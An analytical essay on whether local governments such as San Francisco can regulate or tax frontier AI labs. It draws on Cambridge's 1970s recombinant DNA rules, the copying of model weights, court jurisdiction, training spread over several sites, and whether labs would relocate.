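Luis Campos, a historian of science profiled in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026), sees today's arguments over AI as raising the same question as the 1976 hearings about who may shape a powerful technology. The two cases are less alike in practice, partly because the biologists' hazard was in a room that an inspector could enter. When Biogen applied to move to Cambridge, the review board found that the neighborhood's wooden sewers were leaky and more than a century old, and the company promised to sterilize its waste before it reached them. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president ended up sampling water from the drains.

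A frontier lab has no drain of this kind. An inspector in San Francisco could usefully check who has access to the model weights, whether staff follow the lab's security rules, and whether they ran the safety tests they promised. But the chips are mostly in other states, and a model can do harm wherever someone uses it, including in ways the tests didn't cover.

Cambridge's lay board also had existing safety rules to work from. Weeks before the board was formed, the NIH had published a scheme that graded experiments by risk and set precautions for each grade, so the board only had to decide whether to trust the scheme and what to add to it. This partly answers the objection that cities lack the expertise to regulate AI. It shows that ordinary residents can question experts and sensibly judge a standard that specialists have written, though not that they could write one themselves. A city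 regulating frontier AI would need a comparable document, detailed enough for an inspector to apply. The obvious candidates are the safety plans that California requires large AI labs to publish, but each lab writes its own.

Another advantage of borrowing was that the 1977 ordinance automatically adopted later amendments to the NIH guidelines. A city that relied on a citizens' board to rewrite its technical rules whenever the science changed would have trouble keeping up with AI, since a lab can release a new model in the months the Cambridge board needed for one report.

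The last difference is who could leave. Harvard had been in Cambridge for 340 years and was not going to move over a laboratory permit, so the council had a strong bargaining position. Biogen told the city that it preferred Cambridge but didn't have to be there. An AI lab that rents its offices is more like Biogen than Harvard, so a city would probably have to bargain with it as Cambridge did in 1980, offering predictable procedures in return for the company's acceptance of strict ones.

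### A local vote on a risk to everyone

The people of Cambridge claimed a say over recombinant DNA research without knowing that the risk was local. In 1976 Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why anyone should talk only about Cambridge, since people came to Harvard from all over and an escaped organism might concern the whole world. Scheffler credits Vellucci and his allies with turning what people had seen as a general danger, or a danger to laboratory workers, into a matter of municipal health. This history complicates the objection that recombinant DNA is a poor comparison for AI because it endangered only the neighbors, while an AI catastrophe would also harm outsiders.

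The critic can still reasonably appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that those whom a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is for, that people without a say in the decisions that significantly affect their lives are subject to forces they can hardly control. The principle conflicts with the usual practice, which Fung and Gray describe as giving authority over a fixed territory to the citizens who live in it. If an AI model trained in San Francisco could help someone start an epidemic in Lagos, the principle gives the people of Lagos a claim to be heard that a vote by San Francisco's supervisors does not satisfy.

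Taken strictly, however, the critic's principle also rules out California and the United States as the bodies to govern frontier AI. Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until someone has made it, and the outcome depends on who was allowed to vote. The consistent solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most important decisions is nearly everyone on earth. The principle is therefore an argument for world government, or at least for international agreements, and it gives no particular reason to prefer state control to city control.

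*Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes a milder version that gives people influence in proportion to their stakes. People who live beside a laboratory would have more influence over the risk of a fire or a leak than people a thousand miles away, because they have more to lose. But they would get no extra influence over the risk of a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals across the country, which threatens them no more than anyone else.

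Defenders of local control can reply that a host community decides only on what terms the work may happen in its own territory, not whether the technology should exist, and everyone else remains free to host the work on other terms. The Massachusetts judges reasoned similarly when they found that Cambridge had tried only to keep part of the nation's weapons research outside the city, not to dictate that research. This reply is a good defense of a city that refuses the work or adds conditions, but a poor one of a city that approves something dangerous, because the city then accepts a risk on behalf of outsiders who had no vote.

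The reply also depends on whether the work can be done elsewhere. The judges upheld the Cambridge ban partly because the research could easily move to another city, and Nevins suggests that Oakland's location among so many naval bases may have counted against the city because it was harder to replace. San Francisco, which has two leading labs, is more like Oakland. If a rule there could change how labs develop AI, people elsewhere would have more reason to object, and a court might have more reason to call it interference in national affairs. A small town with one data center would have a stronger case in court but much less influence over AI.

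## Do model weights escape local law because they can be copied anywhere?

Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them quickly and cheaply, but copying puts them beyond a court's power only if somebody outside the lab gets a copy. While a lab keeps its weights to itself, a judge can give the lab orders, largely regardless of where the files are. Once a thief has taken the weights or the lab has published them, no local government can get them back. Even then, whoever has the files needs chips, electricity and skilled staff to serve many users or build a better model.

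### The size of a model

If a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the weights total one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 billion bits a second moves them in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes.

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took up 1.56 terabytes when Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, downloaded it. Those files would fit on a portable drive and cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 21 minutes. Sending them from home would take about two and a half days at 60 megabits a second, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives as a typical upload speed.

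Running the model is harder than copying its weights. Yotta Labs (2026), which also sells computing, notes that a server with eight large AI chips has about 1.5 terabytes of chip memory, so the weights alone would fill it and leave no room for the model to work. Hyperstack used four servers to run it. NVIDIA (2026) describes running "frontier-class" models on eight of its desk-sized DGX Spark computers, so a determined group could run some very capable models from an office. Serving the public takes far more computing, and it used about half of OpenAI's huge capacity in 2025.

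Training a successor also takes more than the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the existing K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and the training software rewards success. This post-training covered hundreds of subject areas. Others could already download K3, but they would have needed the chips, the practice tasks and the engineers to do the same. Developers also don't usually publish their methods in full. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the training-data information that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

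### Closed, stolen and published weights

A judge with jurisdiction over a lab can order it to stop using its closed weights, or to delete them, even if they are stored in another state. American courts have long distinguished orders to a person from orders about a thing. In *Fall v. Eastin* (1909), a Washington State court had ordered a man to transfer land in Nebraska to his former wife. When he refused, an officer of the court signed a deed in his place. The US Supreme Court held that the deed had no force in Nebraska, although the Washington court could have punished the man for disobeying.

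Regulators have already ordered AI developers to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. The company had to find and delete the files, so the commission did not need to know which servers they were on. A local court could issue the same kind of order if it had a valid law to apply.

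Stolen weights are harder for local law to reach, because a court can give orders only to people it can identify and bring before it. A district attorney could prosecute an employee who helped the thief, and a judge could stop a local business from using files it knew to be stolen, but neither could recover a copy on a server abroad. It is more useful to act before a theft, and SB 53 already requires California's large labs to explain how they secure unreleased weights.

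Once a company publishes a model's weights, neither it nor anyone else can recall them. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and released the weights on November 4 through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A court with jurisdiction over Hugging Face could make it take down the page, but people who had already downloaded the files would keep them. They might not need American chips to run the model either, since TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei has announced support for it on its own systems. Moonshot's last chance to limit what strangers could do with the model was before the release, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking material from the training data.

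National governments have the same difficulty. Mozilla says that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from publishing weights, but it would not have removed copies held in Shanghai.

How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, but the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

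Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a gap of 6-7 months in hacking ability. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that an independent tester initially scored the model above every closed one except Claude Opus 5.5. All these figures cover only publicly available models. Labs may have had better ones in private for some time, so the true gap is probably wider.

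### Training one model at several sites

If a lab can also spread training over several places, each place has less power over it. This is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. In a common arrangement, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. After every step, the groups combine their proposed changes to the weights, and none can continue until this is finished. A slow link between sites therefore leaves expensive chips idle. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) say in *Pooling Europe's compute* that until recently developers had to concentrate the compute for the most advanced models at a single site.

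The largest labs have spread training across multiple clusters of chips. According to *multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites, and OpenAI confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Microsoft has built a network to join data centers in different regions into one training system.

Meta has published the most detail about training across buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, then trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings, and has run jobs of that size across buildings since. The links it uses are near the short end of a range of tens to hundreds of kilometers. Meta wants to spread its training further because local grids cannot supply enough power at one location for its planned runs.

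How much training slows down when it is spread across sites depends heavily on how engineers divide the work. Li and colleagues cut the link between two groups of chips to a sixteenth of full capacity and compared two ways of splitting up a model. One method was 28% faster for one model design, but the other was 49% faster for a different design. Long-distance links are also less reliable. Meta's networks lose data more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building. With enough network capacity, the slowdown can be small. Aigazine reports that NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart at more than 96% of the speed of a single site.

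Google has tried to make the sites less dependent on each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a method in which each site works alone for longer before sharing its progress. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which ordinary connections between data centers can provide. This was more than 20 times faster than the conventional method would have been over the same links. In tests of the method, models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for models trained conventionally. But Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the model Google trained across the four regions.

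Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a lab could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites along a 4,800-kilometer fiber network, though nobody has tried anything close to this.

Spreading training across several sites gives any one host community less control over it. When Google's researchers deliberately cut off groups of chips, the rest went on training, and the missing groups rejoined later. A county that closed one of four sites would slow the run without stopping it. A lab also loses less from a single refusal if it is seeking several smaller sites. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele note that electricity companies are usually more willing to supply these than one enormous campus.

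Two things limit this effect. First, spreading a training run over more sites does not create more chips, and each site still needs land, power and local permits. The lab therefore has to deal with more local governments, though each has less leverage. Second, the biggest campuses are still growing. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than three times the computing capacity of Colossus 2, one of today's largest, by the start of 2028. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster in New Albany, Ohio, that produced Meta's latest models, the Muse family. Meta could not quickly replace a cluster of that size.

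### A court order and four copies

Suppose a lab headquartered in San Francisco runs a model on servers in California, Indiana, Texas and Virginia. The city attorney proves in the San Francisco Superior Court that the lab lied to customers about what the model does with their data. The judge orders the lab to stop using the model until it fixes the problem.

The Superior Court serves one county, but it is a California state court, and its power over a defendant extends beyond that county. Because the lab is headquartered in California, the court has jurisdiction over it for claims arising anywhere. The order binds the lab, its officers, employees and agents, and usually anyone else who knows about the order and helps the lab break it. The lab would therefore have to switch off the copies in all four states, and the court would not need to send anyone to Texas to do it.

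The company that owns the Indiana servers was not part of the case. If it only rents machines to the lab, that hardly matters, because the lab's own staff can shut the model down. If it also sells the model to its own customers under a license, the city might have to sue it separately. An Indiana county court would have less power over the lab than the San Francisco court, because it could generally hear only claims connected with what the lab does in Indiana. Renting some servers there might not support many claims.

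The judge can demand sworn statements and server records to check that the lab has obeyed. The fines for disobedience are small. California caps an ordinary contempt fine at $1,000. Intentionally breaking an injunction under its unfair competition law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day counting separately. At one violation a day, the lab would owe up to about $2.2 million a year, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The city could try to raise the total by counting every affected customer as a violation. The lab's officers would have more to fear, since a judge can jail someone who refuses to take a required step that they are able to take.

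If the lab had no staff or property in California, the city would have to go to courts elsewhere. The Constitution requires states to honor each other's final judgments, and courts routinely enforce debts on that basis. Orders to do or stop doing something are harder to enforce in another state. In *Baker v. General Motors* (1998), the US Supreme Court explained that states use their own methods to enforce each other's judgments, so a Texas judge would use Texas procedures. A temporary order issued before trial might not count as a final judgment.

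The order could fail in San Francisco too. A judge can order a company to act outside the state, but only if the law the company broke justifies the order. The lab would argue that deceiving Californians is no reason to switch off a server that handles only Texan customers, and the judge might well limit the order to California or just make the lab correct its statements. An appeal could also cause delay, because California law generally suspends an order to do something, such as delete files, until the appeal is over, though it does not usually suspend an order to refrain from doing something.

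The lab could also try to evade the order by training the model a little more, giving it a new name and claiming that the order did not apply. A careful judge would write the order to cover any model derived from the first, but would still depend on employees to reveal whether the lab had obeyed. If a thief had taken a fifth copy before the trial, the order would not affect that copy.

### Copying and development

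Even if the lab obeyed completely, people in San Francisco could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Given the gap Raschka measured in early December, a rule that delayed one lab's releases by more than about three months would leave that lab's newest public model behind one that anyone can download for free. This seriously limits what a city can achieve by restricting a single lab, at least if it wants to keep a dangerous ability from becoming available anywhere.

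But Moonshot did not need a copy of the lab's weights to reach that level, because it trained its own model with its own staff and computing power. The limit on the city therefore comes from competition between developers, and it would exist even if every lab guarded its weights perfectly. The limit is weaker if followers rely on the leaders' methods and results, because a rule that slows a leading lab will then slow the followers as well, though probably by less. The savings that Denain and Wu expect for imitators suggest that this reliance is substantial.

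The ease of copying is also weak evidence about whether a city can influence the lab's next model. The San Francisco lab could put its weights on servers in a fifth state within the hour and still be bound by the order. It would have to move its headquarters and officers to leave the judge's jurisdiction.

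## Would AI labs leave a place that regulated them?

Companies often threaten to move when a government proposes a rule they dislike. AI companies have warned several times since 2024 that California might drive them out, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since rented far more space there. Elon Musk moved the headquarters of several companies to Texas, but many of their engineers stayed in California. These examples don't show how a lab would respond to an expensive rule, because California has not imposed one.

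### Mobile firms and city limits

The economist Charles Tiebout set out the basic theory in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He wanted to know how a local government could find out what its residents were willing to pay for. In his model, people choose among many towns with different taxes and services and settle in the one that suits them, so a town that charges too much for too little loses residents. The model depends on the strong assumptions that people can move freely, know what every town offers and live on dividends, so they don't have to consider where the jobs are.

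The political scientist Paul Peterson extended Tiebout's idea from households to business in *City Limits* (1981). He started from the fact that a nation can use passports, tariffs and currency rules to control what crosses its borders, but a city cannot stop workers or capital from leaving. He concluded that cities eagerly pursue policies that attract taxpayers, such as building a port, and avoid redistribution, which taxes people who can leave for the benefit of people who pay little. By this reasoning, a city's safety rule for frontier models looks like redistribution, because the lab bears the cost and most of the people the rule protects live elsewhere and pay the city nothing.

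Richard Schragger, a law professor, disagrees in *City Power* (2016), arguing that a city's policies have little to do with whether its economy grows. Growth depends more on where firms and workers have already gathered. Firms that need to be near each other cannot easily leave, so a city that has them can regulate more than Peterson thought possible. Schragger thinks state legislatures restrict cities more than mobile capital does.

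A simple inequality shows where Peterson and Schragger differ. Let *c* be the yearly cost of a rule to a lab, *a* the yearly value of its present location over the best alternative, and *m* the cost of moving, spread over the years that follow. The lab gains by leaving only if *c* > *a* + *m*. Peterson's conclusion holds for an industry in which *a* and *m* are small, as they might be for a call center, while Schragger's holds where *a* is large.

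### Why AI firms cluster

Alfred Marshall explained in 1890 why firms in one trade gather in one place even when rents there are high. They share a pool of skilled workers, support specialized suppliers, and pick up each other's ideas.

The local labor pool probably matters most to AI labs. Engineers who know how to train very large models can change employers in San Francisco without moving, which makes them easier for labs there to hire. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor in the same city. California law makes such moves easier because the state has refused to enforce most noncompete agreements since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Labs can also find local investors who understand the business and lawyers who have handled similar deals.

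Shared ideas are harder to measure, but the economist Enrico Moretti found a way in a 2021 study of inventors. Kodak dominated Rochester, New York, until digital photography ruined its business, and the city's high-tech workforce shrank by about half after 1996. Moretti looked at Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography. By 2007, their patent output had fallen by about a fifth relative to that of similar inventors in other cities. Their own employers had not collapsed, so the most likely explanation is that they had fewer other inventors nearby to learn from and work with.

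Rough arithmetic suggests how large *a* could be for a lab. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on personnel at a rate of about $6.3 billion a year. A rule that cost it $10 million a year would equal about 0.16% of that, so moving to escape the rule would lose money if the move made staff even 0.2% less productive. A rule that cost $1 billion a year would equal 16%, close to the loss Moretti found in Rochester. At that cost, leaving would be worth considering even if the cluster is very valuable.

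### How concentrated the industry is

The most recent evidence comes from San Francisco's office market. AI firms' demand for American office space rose 85% in a year, according to Dina, and much of that demand was for space on a few San Francisco streets. The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) reports that tenants had leased about 6.4 million square feet in the city by mid-June, a pace last seen in 1996. The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026) attributes 30% of the city's leasing since 2023 to AI companies.

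According to the same article, 29.7% of San Francisco's offices were empty. That was down from 34.7% a year earlier, the biggest improvement in the country, but the city still needs the labs as tenants. This weakens its bargaining position even if the labs also need San Francisco.

Anthropic has committed itself to San Francisco for years ahead. In January 2026 it took a 13-year lease on all 27 stories of 300 Howard Street, where it plans to move its headquarters in 2027 (SFist, 2026, citing the San Francisco Chronicle). It also turned its sublease of 240,000 square feet nearby into a long-term lease, according to CoStar News. The Real Deal's *Anthropic expands HQ amid hopes of AI-fueled office rebound* (2025) and *Anthropic’s SF leasing spree continues with another 100K sf* (2026) report two more leases of about 100,000 square feet each. The four leases total about 860,000 square feet, up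 from less than 18,000 at one time.

A long lease does not tie a company down completely, because the company can sublet the space. Anthropic, for example, subleased its present headquarters from the software company Slack.

At the start of 2026, about 1,300 of Anthropic's 2,500 employees worked in the Bay Area, so nearly half worked elsewhere. The company has since added offices in other American research centers. Feedbagel reports a 113,000-square-foot lease in Seattle's South Lake Union, and Banker & Tradesman reports a 24,000-square-foot office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with room for 120 people. Together, the two are less than a sixth the size of the San Francisco offices.

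OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco's Mission Bay district covers nearly 1 million square feet, and the company has also started to rent in Silicon Valley. Neely (2026), in *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*, contrasts this with earlier technology booms, when Google, Meta and Apple started in Silicon Valley and expanded north to attract young workers who wanted to live in the city. Companies now start in San Francisco and expand south into Silicon Valley, where office vacancy has fallen to 14.1%, the lowest in the Bay Area.

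The cluster covers the whole Bay Area, and San Francisco is only one of about a hundred cities in it. A lab that disliked a San Francisco ordinance could therefore move to Mountain View or South San Francisco and keep nearly all its staff, suppliers and contacts. In the inequality, *a* is large for a lab considering leaving California but may be close to zero for one considering leaving only San Francisco. Peterson's theory could therefore be right about San Francisco and Schragger's about California. The early biotechnology companies chose between Cambridge, Somerville and Boston in much the same way.

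Other countries' labs cluster too. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google kept the researchers there after buying the company in 2014. OpenAI chose London for its first foreign office in 2023. Z.ai and Moonshot are both in Beijing. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, where Moonshot's founder studied. Hangzhou has Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and DeepSeek, whose founder studied at the city's Zhejiang University.

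These places support the idea that labs grow up near a supply of researchers and then stay, but they also show that the supply need not be in California. DeepSeek built very capable models in Hangzhou, which few people in the industry had thought of as a center of AI research, and MiniMax did the same in Shanghai. A Bay Area lab that wanted to move would have several cities to choose from, though moving an established research team is harder than starting one. Residents of Beijing and Hangzhou do not choose their city governments in competitive elections, so these cities are evidence about clustering but not about local democracy.

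### Threats to leave, and what followed

A company that says it may leave could mean that it will incorporate in another state, which takes some paperwork and a vote, that its founder will move house, or that it will name a different city as its headquarters. It could also mean that it will hire new staff elsewhere or ask its researchers to relocate. Only these last two would take much AI development out of a government's territory.

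Anthropic's prospectus contains a small example of the difference between a company's official address and where its staff work. It lists the company's principal executive offices as 548 Market Street, "PMB 90375," where PMB stands for private mailbox. The staff work a few blocks away on Howard Street.

**SB 1047**, a 2024 California bill, would have required labs to be able to shut down their most powerful models and would have let the state sue over severe harms. In August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of the uncertainty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said talk of moving headquarters was theater and a negotiating tactic, since the bill covered companies that did business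 in California wherever they were based.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later, OpenAI had nearly 1 million square feet of space in Mission Bay. The debate alone did not drive the company away, but the prediction was about what would happen if the bill became law, so it was never tested.

OpenAI had made a similar threat in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Within two days Altman said it had no plans to leave, and it opened an office in Dublin later that year. Withdrawing a product from a market is different from moving a lab, however, and American cities are too small for a threat to withdraw a product to mean much.

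**OpenAI's restructuring.** A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and in 2024 the company began planning to restructure its for-profit business to raise more money. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have gone to court to block the plan. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if he did. The company said it had no plans to leave.

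Altman then assured Bonta in mid-October that OpenAI would continue and expand its operations in the state, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path* (2025). On October 27 the two sides signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the nonprofit would keep control of a new for-profit public benefit corporation. Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan. MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) reports that OpenAI in return committed, among other things, to put safety first and to remain in California.

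The state was thus able to bargain over whether OpenAI would leave. Bonta had a power that OpenAI needed him not to use, and he obtained a promise to stay in exchange for not using it. San Francisco had no comparable power and was not a party to the agreement. OpenAI could move its headquarters to San Jose and still be in California. A promise to "remain" in the state, as the attorney general announced it, could also leave the company free to hire most of its new researchers in London or Seattle.

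Moving its headquarters to Texas would not have freed OpenAI from oversight by the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated. The attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is all of humanity. The Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) describes a separate review that began in October 2024, with its own outside lawyers and a financial adviser.

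Elon Musk has carried out more threats to relocate than anyone else in the technology industry. In May 2020, health officials in Alameda County, California, kept Tesla's Fremont car factory closed because of the pandemic. Musk said he would move the company's headquarters to Texas or Nevada, and in 2021 he moved it to Austin. But the factory stayed in Fremont, and in 2023 Tesla opened what it called its global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto.

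In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX and the social media company X would also move their headquarters to Texas, citing a new California law about transgender pupils. X closed its San Francisco office and told the staff there to work from San Jose or from a Palo Alto building it would share with xAI, Musk's AI company, so many of the engineers stayed in California. A month after the announcement, Musk publicly supported SB 1047.

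Musk has other reasons for changing where his companies are incorporated. A Delaware judge struck down his Tesla pay package in January 2024, and in June shareholders voted to reincorporate the company in Texas. Reincorporating changed which state's law governs disputes between Tesla and its shareholders, but it did not require any engineer to move.

**The billionaire tax.** Proposition 40, on California's ballot in November 2026, would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The union that sponsored it wanted the revenue to replace federal healthcare money. As drafted, it applied to anyone living in California on January 1, 2026, so billionaires who wanted to avoid it by moving had to leave long before the vote.

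The best documented departures in the record are those of owners. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, among the billionaires who began cutting ties with the state, but Google's engineers did not have to follow them. Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay for eight years, and arranged with Meta a way to pay the tax without losing his ownership stake.

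Opponents of the tax mostly campaigned against it. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of response voice, in which a dissatisfied person stays and complains, as distinct from exit, in which the person leaves. California's billionaires could afford a large campaign, and the main committee against the tax raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1 and that the union plans to try again in 2028. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that voters also approved a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact.

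Fear that rich residents would leave probably also influenced the result. Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the state medical association opposed the tax, partly because California's budget depends on income tax from its richest residents. A threat to leave can therefore change a law even if few people would have left, and nobody can find out afterwards how many would have.

Yet LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes. Many AI researchers earn enough to care about such taxes. The best evidence on how high earners respond comes from California's 2012 increase in income tax rates of up to three percentage points. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found that an additional 0.8% of taxpayers in the new top bracket left the state the following year. Their departure cost the state significant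 revenue, but more than 99% of taxpayers in that bracket did not leave because of the tax.

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence regulation through politics. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund with more than $100 million to back candidates who favor lighter regulation. If companies can help elect legislators who share their views, they have less need to relocate.

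### An expensive rule

After Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, no frontier lab left California because of it, and Anthropic signed its 13-year lease four months later. This is weak evidence about regulation in general because the law required too little to give labs a reason to leave. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other labs already followed.

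Because of a selection effect, the absence of departures also doesn't show whether the labs' threat to leave is empty or has already kept rules lenient. A government that fears losing its labs will pass only rules they can tolerate, so they will stay even if stricter rules would have driven them out. Firmly rooted labs would stay under stricter rules too. Labs have stayed in California, but the legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it, so either explanation fits.

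We also can't safely predict how labs would respond to severe rules from how they respond to mild ones. Each lab stays in the Bay Area partly because the others are there. If a rule persuaded one lab to move, and some of its competitors' researchers followed, the remaining labs would have less reason to stay. Labs might therefore stay through years of gradually rising costs and then leave at around the same time. This is more likely if a rule affects all the leading labs equally, since each would know that the others had the same reason to go.

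Research on other scientists gives the sceptic some support. In a 2017 study, Moretti and Daniel Wilson followed America's most productive patent holders, the people most like a lab's senior researchers, and found them quite sensitive to state taxes. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the number moving there from the other state rose by about 1.8% in the long run. Few of them move in any one year, so the effect on where they live builds up slowly.

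One AI company has moved its researchers. Manus, a Chinese company that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore in 2025 and laid off most of its other employees in China. American limits on investment in Chinese AI had made it hard for the company to grow in China. Manus had only about 120 employees there and relied on other companies' models, so it was much easier to move than OpenAI would be. When Meta agreed to buy Manus, China's commerce ministry opened a review of the sale. Peterson said that nations have this kind of control over departing capital but cities don't.

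The people who run a lab may care about more than cost. Anthropic's prospectus describes a trust with no financial stake that elects most of the board, and a founder-owned company that holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to move somewhere cheaper. Anthropic also wants stricter rules. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting are no longer enough for the most powerful systems. But Anthropic was asking for state laws, which would also bind its competitors. It might not support a city ordinance that applied to it and not to a lab in Palo Alto.

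If a costly rule did push labs away, they would probably start by hiring elsewhere. Anthropic grew from 2,500 employees to about 5,300 in the first nine months of 2026. Had it put every new employee outside the Bay Area, the area's share of its staff would have fallen from 52% to about 25% without Anthropic moving any employees or its headquarters. Its leases suggest that it didn't do this, but a fast-growing lab can change where most of its staff work before a city could notice and amend its ordinance.

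The labs could also come to depend less on the Bay Area for reasons unrelated to regulation. They stay mostly for the skilled people there, but they are using their own models to do more of the coding and experiments. A lab that needed fewer researchers would have less reason to pay San Francisco's rents, and its location would depend more on where it could get chips and electricity.

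## Can local taxes influence AI development?

Local governments have firmer legal authority to tax AI companies than to regulate AI safety. San Francisco may lack the authority to license training runs, but it already taxes the companies that order them. A city with a lab can tax the lab's sales and payroll, and a county with a data center can tax the buildings and the computers inside. These taxes can raise a great deal of money for a local government and still be too small to change what a lab develops.

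### San Francisco's bill for a lab

San Francisco taxes gross receipts, meaning revenue before a company subtracts its costs, so a lab owes the tax even in a year when it loses money. If the company also does business elsewhere, the city counts only part of its revenue. According to the San Francisco Treasurer, Proposition M, which voters approved in November 2024, bases 75% of that calculation on sales to customers in the city and 25% on the share of the company's payroll there. In 2026 a technology company pays 1.68% on San Francisco receipts above $250 million, plus 0.82% under a second tax that funds services for homeless people.

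Suppose a lab has revenue of $30 billion a year, makes 1% of its sales to customers in San Francisco and pays half its payroll there. Its San Francisco receipts are

0.75 × $300 million + 0.25 × 50% × $30 billion = $3.975 billion.

At the city's graduated rates, the lab owes about $66 million in gross receipts tax and $32 million in homelessness tax, for a total of $98 million. A lab that spent on research computing at Anthropic's recent rate of $9.7 billion in six months would spend that much in less than two days. The public cannot check what OpenAI or Anthropic pays, because San Francisco keeps business tax returns confidential.

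The city's executive pay tax adds little to this. A company owes the tax when its highest-paid manager earns more than 100 times the median pay of its San Francisco staff, and the rate is 0.02% to 0.12% of its San Francisco receipts. If the median employee at a lab's San Francisco office earned $400,000, the top manager could earn $40 million before the tax applied. Even at the highest rate, the hypothetical lab would owe less than $5 million.

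In June 2026, labor unions asked San Francisco voters to raise the executive pay tax through Proposition D. The proposed rates were 0.183% to 1.121% of gross receipts for most affected companies (Ballotpedia, *San Francisco, California, Measure D, Changes to Top Executive Pay Tax Initiative*). City officials expected the measure to raise $250 million to $300 million a year (Fox Business, *San Francisco voters reject tax hike targeting companies with highly paid executives*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Chamber of Commerce warned that businesses would leave or refuse to open. Voters rejected the measure by about 54% to 46% (Mission Local, 2026). They also rejected the Chamber's rival measure, Proposition C, so the rates set in 2024 still apply.

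Proposition D would have cost the hypothetical lab at most about $45 million a year, less than it would spend on computing in a day. The same rate would hurt a supermarket chain with a 2% profit margin. A city that taxes all large companies under one law therefore can't easily set a rate as high as a lab could afford, because other employers would have a much stronger reason to threaten to leave.

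### Do large companies pay or leave?

The payroll part of San Francisco's formula gives a lab a reason to put its staff in another city. In the example, that part accounts for about $94 million of the $98 million. If the lab had 5,300 employees, as Anthropic did in September 2026, each employee it kept in San Francisco would add about $35,000 a year to its taxes. Mountain View, 35 miles south, also taxes large employers per employee, but the top rate was only about $150 when voters approved the tax in 2018.

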